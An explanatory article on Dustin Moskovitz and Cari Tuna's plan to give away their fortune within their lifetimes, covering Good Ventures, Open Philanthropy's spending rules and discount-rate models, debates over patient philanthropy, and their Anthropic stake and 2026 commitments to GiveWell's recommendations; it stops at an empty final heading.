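# Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna's plan to give away their fortune within their lifetimes

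## The pledge and the first spending rule, 2010 to 2015

Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna, a former newspaper reporter, are American philanthropists who intend to give away nearly all of their wealth while they are alive. They give mainly through Good Ventures, the foundation they started in 2011, and take most of their advice from Coefficient Giving, a research and grantmaking organization called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. By that month they had given more than $4 billion to global health, animal welfare, the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) and other causes, according to the Associated Press' *Billionaire Cari Tuna on why the organization she started will offer free* (2025). They have yet to give away most of their money. Coacci (2025), in *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife giving away their $20*, put Moskovitz's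 own fortune at $10 billion, in addition to $10 billion the couple had placed in the foundation.

Moskovitz and Tuna's plan is a spend-down, in which donors give away all their capital by a set time. The more familiar perpetual foundation gives away roughly its investment returns and keeps the capital indefinitely. Donors who choose to spend down must still decide how fast to give. Moskovitz and Tuna were in their mid-twenties when they committed themselves, so they had decades to carry it out.

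The money comes from Facebook. Moskovitz was one of Mark Zuckerberg's roommates at Harvard and became the company's third employee and its chief technology officer. He left in 2008 and co-founded Asana, which sells project management software. Shortly before Facebook went public in 2012, he still held 7.6% of it, nearly 134 million shares, and the Inquirer's *Facebook billionaire shuns luxury for startup life* put his worth at more than $4 billion. *Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz* (Cha, 2014), a Washington Post profile that drew on Tuna's first major interview, cited a *Forbes* estimate of $8.1 billion.

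Tuna was a junior reporter at the *Wall Street Journal* when a colleague set her up on a blind date with Moskovitz in 2009. She soon left the paper to work on their giving full time. *Good Ventures*, a Stanford business school case (Arrillaga-Andreessen and Murray 2015), gives the year as 2010, while Cha gives it as 2011. The advice she heard most was to pick a cause she believed in. This didn't help much, because she wanted to do the most good she could and had no fixed view about which field that would be in. Her list of candidate causes grew to hundreds, including malaria, microfinance, nuclear security and asteroid strikes. She quickly ruled out asteroid strikes because NASA already tracks the big asteroids. For each cause, she and her colleagues asked how many people it affected and how badly, whether anyone could do something about it, and how many others were already trying.

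Tuna's thinking was closest to that of Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, two former hedge-fund analysts who ran GiveWell, a charity evaluator they had started in 2007. She joined its board in April 2011, and that December Good Ventures announced substantial grants to the charities GiveWell rated highest. In *GiveWell and Good Ventures*, Karnofsky (2012) described the relationship between the two organizations as a partnership, not a merger. They would "act as a single team" where their interests overlapped, with one list of priorities and one process for funding requests, but each kept full authority over its own money. Their joint work became the Open Philanthropy Project, which separated from GiveWell in 2017.

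Good Ventures has no staff. Tuna explained in Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point* that she and Moskovitz preferred to build a separate organization whose research other donors could also use. As a result, most of the published reasoning about how fast the couple should give comes from their advisers. Moskovitz and Tuna set the goal but have written much less about it.

### The lifetime goal

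Bill and Melinda Gates and Warren Buffett started the Giving Pledge in 2010 to encourage other billionaires to give. Loomis (2011), in *Charity on a grand scale*, counted 69 billionaires who signed in the first year. Signatories commit at least half of their wealth to charity, either during their lives or at death, so a signatory can keep the whole fortune until death, leave half of it to charity in a will, and still fulfill the pledge. Coacci noted that some signatories have not done even that.

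Moskovitz and Tuna signed the Giving Pledge in December 2010, and at 25 Tuna was the youngest person ever to sign. In their short letter, *Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna*, Moskovitz (2010) wrote that Facebook had earned him capital "beyond my wildest expectations", which he regarded as a tool for helping the world and not as personal wealth. He wrote that over the next few years the couple would begin to pick the causes where their contributions would have the most leverage, and that they would "donate and invest with both urgency and mindfulness". The letter doesn't include a deadline or a share beyond the half that every signatory promises.

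Within a year, Moskovitz had set a deadline for giving the money away. In a *Forbes* interview quoted that September in TNW's *Facebook-made billionaire Dustin Moskovitz still flies economy* (2011), he said that the foundation should have no money left when he died, "or shortly after". In June 2012 Karnofsky wrote that the couple aimed to give "the majority of their net worth within their lifetimes", and in 2013 Moskovitz wrote on Quora that they intended "not to have much left when we die". By 2015 the goal was to give away "the vast majority" of their wealth during their lifetimes and leave no endowment, according to GiveWell's *Good Ventures and giving now vs. later* (2015). When a falling stock market reduced the money available in 2022, Berger and Favaloro (2022) wrote in *Update on Our Planned Allocation to GiveWell's Recommended Charities in 2022* that the main donors still planned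 to give away "virtually all of their wealth within their lifetimes".

The stated share rose from half to virtually all over twelve years. It is hard to tell how much of this was a change of mind and how much was just wording. In *Our Story*, a later letter on the foundation's website, Moskovitz and Tuna wrote that they already knew in 2011 that they wanted to give away the vast majority, which would make Karnofsky's "majority" a loose paraphrase. But Moskovitz's 2011 remark was only about the foundation, and a foundation can spend all its money while its founders stay very rich. As late as 2015, most of the money the couple meant to give was still personal wealth. The 2013 Quora answer is the first statement that clearly means little would be left of either the foundation's money or their own.

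They have given few reasons for the deadline. The fullest account is the Quora answer, which Business Insider reproduced in full in *Dustin Moskovitz, The Second Youngest Billionaire In America, Discusses What It Feels*. Moskovitz wrote that he and Tuna were stewards of capital that had "pooled up around us" but belonged to the world. Some readers objected that businesses do good too and that he shouldn't give everything away. He agreed about businesses, and said he had decades to invest before the "burn down" of the foundation would limit him. But he saw "no strong reasons" to set up a system that would go on investing the money after his death, and he would rather be rid of it before then, like Buffett. He added that money given away goes back into the economy, where other people decide how to use it, so a grant does not destroy capital.

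The answer barely argues against perpetual foundations. Its point about reinvestment is also weaker for some of what Good Ventures buys, such as malaria nets, which wear out. It omits the argument people most often make for spending down, that a foundation drifts from its founder's purposes after the founder dies. Tuna and Moskovitz also give no reason for the deadline in *Our Vision & Values*, an earlier letter from the couple, or in *Our Story*, where they promise only to carry on until they have "moved the last dollar out the door". Tuna has since given a reason for speed, which is slightly different from a reason for a deadline. She told Stanford PACS that Open Philanthropy first identified lead poisoning as a possible focus in 2019 and then waited for more data, while lead continued to do irreversible harm to children.

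### What a deadline does to the yearly gift

Some arithmetic shows how much a lifetime deadline demands. Suppose a donor starts with capital C, earns a real return r on it every year (that is, a return after inflation), and gives the same inflation-adjusted amount G at the end of each year. After N years the capital alone would have grown to C(1 + r)^N. The gifts, together with the returns they would have earned, have taken away G((1 + r)^N − 1)/r. If nothing is to remain, these two must be equal, and rearranging gives the yearly gift as a share of the starting capital:

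G/C = r / (1 − (1 + r)^−N)

With a real return of 5%, the formula gives these results:

| Years until the money runs out | Yearly gift, share of starting capital | Yearly gift from $10 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13.0% | $1.30 billion |
| 20 | 8.0% | $802 million |
| 30 | 6.5% | $651 million |
| 50 | 5.5% | $548 million |
| Never (perpetual foundation) | 5.0% | $500 million |

A donor who plans to spend everything over fifty years therefore needs to spend only about half a percentage point more per year than one who keeps the capital forever. Moskovitz was 31 in 2015, so fifty years was about right for him, and Open Philanthropy later used the same horizon in its planning.

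The percentage that donors must give rises as the deadline approaches. A couple who gave only their 5% return for the first twenty of those fifty years would still have all their capital, and would then have to give an amount equal to 6.5% of that capital every year for the remaining thirty. If they waited forty years, they would have to give 13% a year for the last ten. The percentage also rises for donors who give the same amount every year. Ten years into a twenty-year plan, they have about 62% of their capital left, and the same gift is 13% of what remains. A rising percentage can therefore mean that donors are giving faster, or only that they are on schedule.

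The formula also assumes the same return every year, but much of Moskovitz's wealth was stock in one technology company, whose return varies from year to year.

### The 2015 rule

By 2015 the Open Philanthropy Project had about ten full-time staff, who were mostly learning about causes and building the organization. But GiveWell's researchers already knew its top charities about as well as they could know any charity, and those charities had room for a great deal of money that year. Good Ventures could have given them anything from nothing to more than $100 million, and it asked its advisers how much to give. GiveWell published the answer that November, with a budget for the year's grants, a benchmark that each grant had to beat, and a set of adjustments.

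The budget was 5% of available capital, meaning all the wealth the couple intended to give, whether or not it was in a foundation yet. GiveWell had two reasons for the figure. First, American law requires private foundations to pay out at least 5% a year, so giving less would be slow by the standards of other large foundations. The rule itself hardly affected the couple, because most of their money was outside the foundation. Second, 5% was roughly the real return they could expect, so giving at that rate would keep the capital about level and preserve their options. In effect, GiveWell was recommending that they act like a perpetual foundation for the time being. The percentage would rise as the staff got better at finding grants. When the staff reached "peak capacity", the couple would move to "peak giving", a rate that would use up the whole fortune within their lifetimes. GiveWell set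 no date for the peak, though O'Neil (2015), in *Wringing the Most Good Out of a Facebook Fortune*, reported that Open Philanthropy's grants would eventually reach hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

In practice, giving stayed far below the 5% ceiling. *Forbes* put the fortune at more than $9 billion by then, and 5% of that is about $450 million. By O'Neil's account, Good Ventures had made $77 million in grants in total, including a single $25 million gift in August 2015 to GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to very poor households. That total was less than 1% of the fortune, given over about four years. Staff time limited giving, and GiveWell was open about being short of time relative to money.

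GiveWell used the same kind of cash transfer as its benchmark. It reasoned that a donor could give away very large sums this way at any point in the next couple of decades, so a grant that does less good than giving the same money to some of the world's poorest people is probably not worth making. The benchmark counted only the good done by the transfer itself. It excluded the benefit of early gifts in helping GiveDirectly grow, which would be negligible by the 200 millionth dollar in a year.

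This is a hard test for grants that mainly help Americans. GiveWell assumed that well-being rises with the logarithm of income, so the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to the income of the person who gets it. The average American income was about 100 times what a GiveDirectly recipient consumed in a year. On that assumption, a dollar is worth about 100 times as much to the GiveDirectly recipient, and a $1 million grant for criminal justice reform, for example, would have to produce more than $100 million in financial benefits to Americans, such as higher incomes. GiveWell warned against taking such figures too literally.

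GiveWell also conceded that the benchmark might be too low. A grant should do more good than the best later use of the same money. If the coming decades offered billions of dollars' worth of opportunities far better than cash transfers, money spent on merely good ones in 2015 would have done more good if saved. But GiveWell argued that nobody yet knew where to find several billion dollars' worth of such opportunities, and that spending under 5% of the fortune a year left plenty in reserve. That reasoning was fair while the couple gave well under 5%, but it would not justify using the same benchmark in a year of peak giving. The advisers later replaced cash transfers as the benchmark with an estimate of how much good the last dollar of the fortune would do.

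In a comment on the post, a reader named Evan Gaensbauer asked how anyone could compare cash transfers with work on global catastrophic risks, where the chance of disaster and the effect of a grant are both guesses. The post had only partly addressed this. GiveWell would apply the benchmark strictly to causes its staff knew well, more leniently to causes they were still exploring, and not at all to grants made mainly for learning. AI safety, which Open Philanthropy began funding in 2015, was a very new cause, so the benchmark probably did little to restrain or guide that spending. The budget did have to cover "exit grants", gradually reduced support that would give an organization time to adjust if Good Ventures' advisers changed their minds about it.

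GiveWell still had to decide how to divide the funding between one very large donor and thousands of small ones. It considered waiting until February, after the December rush of individual donations, and having Good Ventures fill the remaining gaps. This would close every gap, but an individual's $100 would then only save Good Ventures $100, and anyone who noticed would have a reason to stop giving. Matching individual donations dollar for dollar would encourage small donors, but would let them determine how much the foundation gave and to whom. GiveWell settled on "splitting", in which Good Ventures pays a fixed fair share regardless of what others give.

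To calculate the share, GiveWell added up two sets of funding gaps. The first set, which totaled $24.9 million, contained the gaps it thought someone must fill. The second contained the gaps that clearly beat cash transfers and also suited individual donors, which were the first eight on its ranked list and half of the ninth. Good Ventures would give the first total or half of the second, whichever was larger. Half of the second was larger, at about $44.4 million, so the full total must have been near $89 million. The money then went to the gaps in order of priority until it ran out. GiveWell chose one half largely to avoid adjusting the figure to fit its own forecast of what individuals would give, which would have brought back the bad incentive.

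The drawback of splitting was that a foundation with billions of dollars to give away deliberately left good opportunities open, hoping others would fund them. GiveWell did not think the approach was close to optimal, and it lasted one year. In 2016, Good Ventures began to base its gifts to the top charities on a budget agreed with Open Philanthropy rather than on the size of the charities' funding gaps. The budget took account of Good Ventures' total giving and its other priorities.

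## Giving now or later: the discount rate and the models, 2016 to 2024

When Moskovitz and Tuna hold back a dollar they could give today, they are betting that it will do more good later. Invested money grows, and grantmakers learn which grants work. But the opportunities to do good may get worse in the meantime. Suppose investments return r a year, learning makes each dollar more effective by a share l a year, and opportunities worsen by a share d a year. Then a gift delayed by t years does

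((1 + r)(1 + l)(1 − d))^t

times as much good as the same gift today. Waiting wins only if the yearly factor is above 1, which for small rates means that r and l together exceed d.

In a 2022 example from Open Philanthropy, $1 million invested at a 7% return grows to about $2 million in ten years. A $1 million grant in 2022 therefore has to do as much good as a $2 million grant in 2032 to rank equally with it. Leaving aside what the funder might learn in the meantime, giving in 2022 would be as good as waiting only if the good done per dollar halved over the ten years, a fall of about 6.5% a year.

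Donors tend to combine every reason against waiting into one "discount rate", which obscures the difference between discounting good and discounting money. Pure time preference discounts the good itself, so saving a child in 2050 matters less than saving one in 2030 just because it is later. A donor who cares equally about all times sets it at zero. The other parts discount money, because a later dollar does less good. As poverty and child mortality fall, the cheapest ways to save a life run out, and other donors fund the best opportunities first. Some saved money may also never do any good. *Reverse engineering the philanthropic discount rate* lists three possible causes: an existential catastrophe, expropriation, and value drift, in which whoever controls the money comes to want something else. A 1% chance of losing the money each year adds up to a 39% chance over fifty years.

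### The last dollar

In December 2016 Open Philanthropy kept its 5% budget but revised its view of what saved money would be worth. Its 2015 benchmark for each grant was cash transfers. In *Good Ventures and Giving Now vs. Later (2016 Update)*, Karnofsky (2016) focused instead on the "last dollar", the final dollar the couple will give when their capital runs out. Saving a dollar now adds a dollar to that final giving, so a grant today should do more good than the last dollar is expected to do.

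GiveWell estimated that its top charities, other than GiveDirectly, did 3 to 7 times as much good per dollar as cash transfers. By the 2015 reasoning, Good Ventures should have given them as much as the budget allowed. But Karnofsky could think of four ways in which billions of dollars might one day do far more good. He might come to accept arguments about the moral importance of future generations; he might come to accept arguments about animals; a cause such as AI safety or pandemic preparedness might turn out to need billions; or something he had not thought of might come up.

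He supposed that each of the four possibilities had an independent 10% chance of making the last dollar five times as good as the top charities. The chance that none of them happens is 0.9^4, or 66%, so the chance that at least one does is 34%. Five times 34% is 1.7, so the last dollar is better than the top charities on average, even if it is worthless in every other case.

Karnofsky offered these numbers only as a rough way of thinking, and they depend heavily on the assumption that the four possibilities are independent. If either all four were true or none were, the chance would be 10%, and that chance would contribute only half the value of a gift to the top charities. The truth is probably somewhere in between. Anyone who comes to put great weight on future generations will probably also find more to fund in AI safety and pandemic preparedness.

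Taken alone, the estimate implied giving the top charities as little as possible. The opposite view, a year earlier, had implied giving them as much as possible, and the difference could be more than $100 million a year. Karnofsky recommended $50 million, about the same as the year before. He thought charities and other donors couldn't plan around a funder whose giving changed with its latest opinion, so he wanted to revisit allocations about once a year and make any cuts slowly. He also worried that he might be badly wrong about unconventional causes, and he was uncomfortable giving almost nothing to proven ways of helping the poor while saving up for speculative projects.

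Benjamin Hoffman, in *GiveWell*, argued that this kind of partial funding made little sense. If the last dollar would do more good than a gift to the top charities, Good Ventures should give them nothing, or cut back until its remaining gifts do as much good as the last dollar. If it wouldn't, a foundation with billions should fill the charities' funding gaps. Hoffman also thought that partial funding misled small donors, who would assume both that these charities were the foundation's best use of money and that there wasn't enough money to fund them fully.

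Open Philanthropy's best reply was that it had published its reasons, and that fully funding the charities might drive away other donors, which would be hard to reverse. On Karnofsky's rough figures, the $50 million did as much good as about $29 million saved for the last dollar would have done, so the compromise cost the equivalent of about $20 million. Hoffman was right that no single estimate of the last dollar justified the sum. But Karnofsky's view had reversed within a year and his estimate might reverse again, so a $20 million loss was tolerable if it avoided acting on that estimate.

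### Simulating fifty years of grants

For the next few years Open Philanthropy assumed, as a rule of thumb, that 10% of available capital would eventually go to "straightforward charity" of the kind GiveWell recommends. Half of that would go out as a fixed share of each year's giving, and the other half could go quickly or slowly, depending on when it would do the most good. In 2019 the rule produced an allocation of $54.6 million.

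In 2020 the staff built a Monte Carlo model, which simulates the future many times with different random values for the uncertain inputs. *2020 Allocation to GiveWell Top Charities* (Karnofsky 2020) lists some of these inputs: how quickly opportunities get worse as spending rises within a year, how quickly they decline as the world improves, how fast other donors increase their giving, and what the assets earn. The staff also considered that GiveWell wanted gradual growth because it expected to find better opportunities in coming years. A range of spending levels came out nearly equal in value. Moskovitz and Tuna prefer to give faster when all else is equal, so Karnofsky chose $100 million, a round number at the top of the range.

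By November 2021, Open Philanthropy had reported the model's main result, that the best way to spend everything over about fifty years was to spend about 9% of assets a year. In 2022 the range was 8–10% of the remaining assets. Both figures applied only to the money meant for work like that of GiveWell's charities, not to the whole fortune.

These rates are well above the 5.5% that would use up a fortune in fifty equal gifts at a 5% return. A simpler formula in *Estimating the philanthropic discount rate*, which goes back to work by Frank Ramsey in 1928, helps explain the gap. It gives the share of a portfolio that a donor with no deadline should spend each year:

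(rη − r + δ) / η

Here δ is the yearly rate at which delay reduces the good done by a given amount of spending, and η measures how quickly extra spending in the same year loses value. Open Philanthropy used 0.375 for η, which means that doubling the funding for GiveWell's recommendations lowers the good done by the next dollar by 23%. With a 5% return, the formula gives 9% if δ is about 6.5%. Adding a fifty-year deadline raises this only to 9.1%. In this simplified version, nearly all of the speed comes from the expectation that waiting makes spending less useful, and very little comes from the couple's deadline.

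The best rate is also very sensitive to δ. It is 6.3% if δ is 5.5%, and 11.7% if δ is 7.5%. Nobody can predict to within one percentage point how fast the world's giving opportunities will shrink.

Berger and Favaloro described the ideal procedure that the simulation approximated. Open Philanthropy would list every grant it could make over the next fifty years and rank them by expected good per dollar, after adjusting the cost of later grants for investment returns. It would then fund them from the top until the money ran out. The cost-effectiveness of the last grant funded would be the funding bar, the minimum for every grant. Open Philanthropy expresses the bar as a multiple, so that "1,000x" means each dollar does as much good as giving $1,000 to someone earning $50,000 a year. In 2022 the bar came out at roughly 1,100x to 1,200x, which was consistent with giving GiveWell's charities between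 $250 million and $450 million that year.

Open Philanthropy estimated that missing the best amount by $100 million in either direction would do about as much harm as wasting $5 million. At the best allocation, the next dollar does equal good wherever it goes, so moving a little money loses almost nothing. The loss is roughly the amount misplaced times half the resulting gap in cost-effectiveness, so the $5 million figure implies a gap of about 10%. The couple's preference for giving quickly could therefore reasonably settle the 2020 decision. But the estimate covers only small departures from the model's answer. If the model's δ is wrong, the best amount is very different. Outsiders had little chance to check the model because Open Philanthropy put off publishing it in each of its 2020, 2021 and 2022 posts.

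Giving a fixed percentage each year would also never use up the fortune. If the couple give a share s of what they have at the start of each year and the rest earns r, then after N years they still have ((1 − s)(1 + r))^N of the original capital. At a 5% return, $10 billion would shrink to about $1.8 billion after fifty years if they gave 8% a year, and to about $600 million if they gave 10%. The yearly gift shrinks along with the capital, a result that Open Philanthropy suspected might be a flaw in its model. After forty years at 8%, they would have a quarter of their capital left, and to give it all away by year fifty they would need to give an amount equal to 13% of that quarter in each of the last ten years.

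### When the market fell

Open Philanthropy's plans for GiveWell changed sharply over the next three years.

| Date | Support for GiveWell's recommendations | Funding bar |
|---|---|---|
| December 2020 | $100 million | About 1,000x |
| November 2021 | $300 million, with $500 million a year planned for 2022 and 2023 | About 1,000x, in new units that made it some 20% lower |
| July 2022 | $350 million | 1,100x to 1,200x |
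| October 2023 | $300 million over three years | Just over 2,000x |

Berger (2021), in *2021 Allocation to GiveWell Top Charities*, gave several reasons for tripling the 2020 figure. The couple's assets had grown, GiveWell was finding more good opportunities, Open Philanthropy now put more value on saving lives, and its modeling supported a lower bar for funding. He called the $500 million a year tentative. By July 2022 the assets had fallen by about 40%, and Open Philanthropy cut that year's $500 million to $350 million. It would probably have cut more if GiveWell had not been on track to find at least $600 million in strong opportunities, compared with the $430 million Open Philanthropy had expected.

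These changes affect GiveWell's charities more than most grantees because their work is easy to expand or shrink. Berger and Favaloro imagined a malaria net charity whose first extra $10 million is worth 1,100x and whose next $10 million is worth 1,000x. For a group researching new malaria treatments, the figures might be 2,000x and 500x. If the bar rises from 950x to 1,050x, the net charity loses half its grant and the researchers lose nothing. With η at 0.375, raising the bar by 10% implies about 22% less funding.

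Berger and Oehlsen gave two reasons for the 2023 cut other than the falling market. Open Philanthropy now planned to spend less on global health and wellbeing than it had expected, partly because it was finding more to fund in global catastrophic risks. It had also started programs, such as one on air quality in South Asia, that offered more good per dollar. The falling market doesn't explain the cut, because assets were by then down about a third from the end of 2021, a smaller loss than in July 2022, yet the bar had nearly doubled. The timing model treated the budget for GiveWell-like work as fixed, so it couldn't be used to assess a decision to change that budget.

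GiveWell had forecast $250 million from Open Philanthropy for 2023 but allocated $100 million of the new commitment to that year, according to *GiveWell raised less than its 10th percentile forecast in 2023*. Its other donors gave $255 million, almost the same as in 2022. GiveWell wrote that the commitment was roughly what it had expected that April. Berger had written in 2022 that he felt some responsibility for GiveWell's funding gap that year, because news of the $500 million plan had led some donors to hold off. Karnofsky had warned in 2016 about disruption from abrupt changes like these. Berger and Oehlsen fixed the new commitment for three years partly to give GiveWell time to adjust.

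### Patient philanthropy and the founder's deadline

All of these models took the couple's lifetime as the limit. Philip Trammell, an economist at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, argued that donors who care equally about all times should often invest for much longer, an approach that became known as patient philanthropy. In *RPTP Is a Strong Reason to Consider Giving Later* (2018), he started from ordinary investors' impatience, or rate of pure time preference (RPTP). Suppose these investors demand a 7% return. If they were perfectly patient, the cost of producing a unit of well-being would be rising by 7% a year. But if 2 points of the 7 only make up for their impatience, the cost is rising by 5%. A donor without that impatience who invests at 7% can do about 2% more good by waiting a year, and faces the same choice the next year.

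The cost of helping the very poor might rise faster than the 7% return for a while, and Trammell accepted that giving now would then be better. But he argued that this can't last forever, because a donor could always give the money to ordinary investors to spend on themselves. By assumption, the cost of their well-being rises by only 5%, so in the long run the cost of the cheapest way to do good can't rise faster than that.

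One reader asked why financial advisers never ask clients about time preference, only about risk tolerance. Trammell replied that the argument was most likely to fail because people have no pure time preference and discount the future only because it is uncertain. He also excluded research funding from the argument, and research is a good part of what Open Philanthropy supports.

*Discounting for patient philanthropists* (Trammell 2020) added other funders to the analysis. A patient donor who shares a cause with impatient donors often does best to invest everything until rich enough to subsidize the impatient donors' later spending. The relative gain from patience is largest when the patient donor has a tiny share of the money. In the simplest cases in *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity* (Trammell 2021), impatient funders pay for everything early on and patient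 ones pay for everything later. For Good Ventures, this would favor waiting in global health, where governments and other donors spend far more than it does. The argument is weaker in farm animal welfare, where few others would fund the work in the meantime.

Even for cash transfers, the case for waiting is fragile. *A Simple Case for Patient Philanthropy* compares a 5.2% real return on shares over the past 125 years with 2.62% yearly income growth at the 10th percentile over the past 35. If well-being rises with the logarithm of income, a gift does about 2.5% more good for each year it is delayed, and 3.5 times as much after fifty years. But GiveWell sometimes assumes that extra income loses value faster than the logarithm implies. That assumption cuts the advantage of waiting to about 1% a year, which a 1% yearly risk of losing the money would cancel.

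The result can also reverse for health charities. *Two arguments against patient philanthropy* (Bouchard, 2025) compares giving GiveWell's top charities $10 billion now with investing it for a century at 7%. At $5,500 a life, giving now would save about 1.8 million people. If the poorest countries are as rich in 2126 as the United States is now, saving a life might cost $7.5 million, and the $8.68 trillion then in the fund would save about 1.2 million. With a 5% return, it would save only about 175,000. Bouchard acknowledged that the comparison depends on how fast those countries grow.

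Bouchard also argued that poor people would rather have the money now. Trammell replied in a comment on *Two arguments against patient philanthropy* that donors should do what is best for people and their descendants, which means being more patient than the recipients would choose. This position is coherent, but it requires donors to overrule the people they are trying to help.

Open Philanthropy's 2021 analysis had already given reasons for donors with a deadline not to wait. Giving opportunities get worse as the world improves. Saved money has only a few decades to grow, and the couple would then have to spend it faster, on lower-ranked grants. The staff also thought they could raise money from other donors more easily while the couple were spending their own.

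None of this shows that the deadline should be the founders' lifetime. The usual argument for that deadline is that foundations can drift from their founders' values. Henry Ford's grandson, Henry Ford II, resigned from the Ford Foundation's board in 1976, complaining that it had lost touch with the capitalism that paid for it. The risk of drift jumps when the founders die, which is a good reason to finish before then. If the risk were instead a steady 1% a year, it would lower a 5.2% return to 4.2%, and waiting might still be better. Living donors change their minds too, as Karnofsky's reversal on the last dollar shows, but they can decide whether the new view is better than the old one, a decision that passes to their successors when they die.

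## Faster giving and the Anthropic stake, 2025 and 2026

In its review of 2024, Open Philanthropy wrote that Good Ventures was nearing the level of spending needed to use up Moskovitz and Tuna's fortune within their lifetimes. But that level rises with the size of the fortune, and Good Ventures' available assets were about 50% higher in December 2025 than at the end of 2023, according to Coefficient Giving's *Allocating $175M to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2026* (2025).

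Growth of 50% over two years is about 22% a year, and that is what remained after the couple's gifts. Just to stop the fortune growing, they would have had to give away about another 22% of it every year. If they had the $20 billion that Coacci reported in November 2025, they started the period with about $13 billion, and the extra giving would have come to about $3 billion a year. Good Ventures gave roughly $550 million in 2024, so it would have had to give about six times as much. (If the couple moved personal wealth into the foundation during those years, the investment returns were lower than 22%, and so was the extra giving needed.)

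A lifetime plan doesn't require the fortune to stop growing right away. With 40 years left and a 5% real return, equal yearly gifts would each be 5.8% of the starting capital. That is about $780 million a year on $13 billion, or $1.17 billion on $20 billion. Good Ventures raised its giving from roughly $550 million in 2024 to a little over $800 million in 2025, which was still only about 70% of the $1.17 billion a year needed to give away $20 billion.

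### Other donors and a new name

Open Philanthropy's staff spent their first decade learning to give away Moskovitz and Tuna's money. Tuna told Stanford PACS that as the couple approached "a spend-down rate", the organization could begin to serve other donors. In 2024, other donors supplied about 15% of the money it raised or directed. Its first pooled fund, the Lead Exposure Action Fund, raised $104 million from the Gates Foundation, Good Ventures and others, more than doubling philanthropic spending on lead poisoning in low- and middle-income countries.

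Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving in November 2025 to mark this change. It directed over $1 billion that year, more than 50% above 2024, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). Over $200 million of this came from donors other than Good Ventures, and the team that works with those donors grew from two people to ten.

The change makes it harder to track how fast the couple themselves are giving. Coefficient Giving's totals now include other donors' money, which its public grants database has generally left out. Those donors also choose their own causes, so how grants are divided between causes no longer simply reflects what the advisers think best.

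### The Anthropic stake

Moskovitz was one of the earliest investors in Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models, and he served as a nonvoting observer on its board. *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Matrice Jacobine, 2026) reproduced much of a New York Times article about the investment from November 19, 2026, the day Anthropic's shares began trading. Mike Levine, a spokesman for Moskovitz and Tuna, told the Times that the couple had transferred their stake to a nonprofit in early 2025 so that they would not personally profit from selling it. He declined to name the nonprofit.

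The date relies on Levine's account. It is consistent with Coacci's November 2025 report that the couple had moved a $500 million stake into a nonprofit vehicle, but Coacci did not date the transfer or the valuation.

The Times said only that the stake is now worth "billions", but its value can be roughly estimated from Anthropic's. Fortune (2026) reported that the company was valued at $380 billion in February 2026, more than it was worth when Coacci wrote. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) gives its value at the listing as $1.5 trillion. If the stake was worth $500 million in February and grew in line with the company, it would be worth about $2 billion, or somewhat less because Anthropic has issued new shares since. If the $500 million was instead the value at the time of the transfer, when Anthropic was much smaller, the stake could now be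 worth several times as much. Both estimates assume that the nonprofit has kept all its shares.

After Anthropic's initial public offering, Moskovitz told the Times, "Cari and I invested in Anthropic to promote safety, not racing," and said that "Anthropic and everyone else on the frontier should slow down and stop racing". *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reported that the company expected to keep about $117 billion from the offering and a concurrent private sale. The shares sold at $83 in the offering and closed at $88.91 on November 20.

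After the transfer, Moskovitz and Tuna can't get richer from Anthropic, but the causes they support may still benefit from its success. If the nonprofit funds the same kind of work as Good Ventures, a higher share price means more money for that work, and the slowdown Moskovitz wants might reduce that funding. Coefficient Giving has a stricter rule for its future investments. It will donate any equity it receives from for-profit AI and biosecurity companies to a charity that buys malaria nets, according to the Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026). By default, neither Coefficient Giving nor Good Ventures will keep a financial interest in those companies. The rule does not cover the couple's older stake in Anthropic.

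### From $175 million to $4.5 billion

The acceleration is easiest to see in the money for GiveWell's recommendations.

| Announced | Commitment | Funding bar for global health and wellbeing |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | $175 million for 2026 | About 2,000x |
| July 2026 | $1 billion for 2026 | About 1,000x |
| November 2026 | A further $1.5 billion for 2027, and $2 billion for malaria over 2027 and 2028 | No new figure |

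When Coefficient Giving chose the $175 million, it expected that amount to be a little over 10% of its 2026 giving. The $1 billion announced in its *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) was nearly as much as it had committed to GiveWell's recommendations over the previous decade. The further commitment announced in Reid's *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028* (2026) brought the three-year total to $4.5 billion. By comparison, GiveWell raised $616 million from all its donors in 2025 and directed $427 million to programs (GiveWell, 2026).

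These are commitments, and the grants come later. By November 30, Coefficient Giving had funded about $373 million of GiveWell's recommendations in 2026, just over a third of the $1 billion. Even when the commitment was $175 million, Coefficient Giving had expected practical limits to stop GiveWell from spending all its funding that year. From 2027 it will pay the malaria money to GiveWell, which will make the grants, so money could leave Good Ventures well before anyone spends it on nets.

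The cut in the funding bar from 2,000x to 1,000x was just as large a change. A health grant must now save a year of healthy life for every $100, instead of every $50. On the 2022 estimate of how quickly extra money loses value, halving the bar corresponds to about six times as much funding.

GiveWell received so much of the new money partly because Coefficient Giving changed how it converts GiveWell's cost-effectiveness estimates into its own units. In 2025, researchers from the two organizations assessed a sample of each other's grants. They nearly agreed about GiveWell's grants, but Coefficient Giving rated its own grants about three times as highly as GiveWell did. Coefficient Giving gave both sides' views equal weight, and so raised its adjustment in GiveWell's favor from 1.18 to 1.6. It also raised its estimate of the share of GiveWell's benefits that come through health from 50% to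 77%, which mattered because it values health more, relative to income, than GiveWell does. Together, the two changes raised its estimate of the cost-effectiveness of GiveWell's recommendations by 44%.

After this revision, 9x in GiveWell's units (nine times as good as its benchmark) equals about 2,000x in Coefficient Giving's, and Coefficient Giving's new 1,000x bar equals about 4.5x in GiveWell's. GiveWell had lowered its own bar from 8x to 6x by July 2026, but 6x still equals about 1,300x in Coefficient Giving's units. The weakest grants GiveWell would make were therefore better than the weakest Coefficient Giving would now accept, so moving money to GiveWell did more good. It was also easy, because GiveWell's charities can expand quickly and Coefficient Giving needed few extra staff to fund them.

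### The reasons for speeding up

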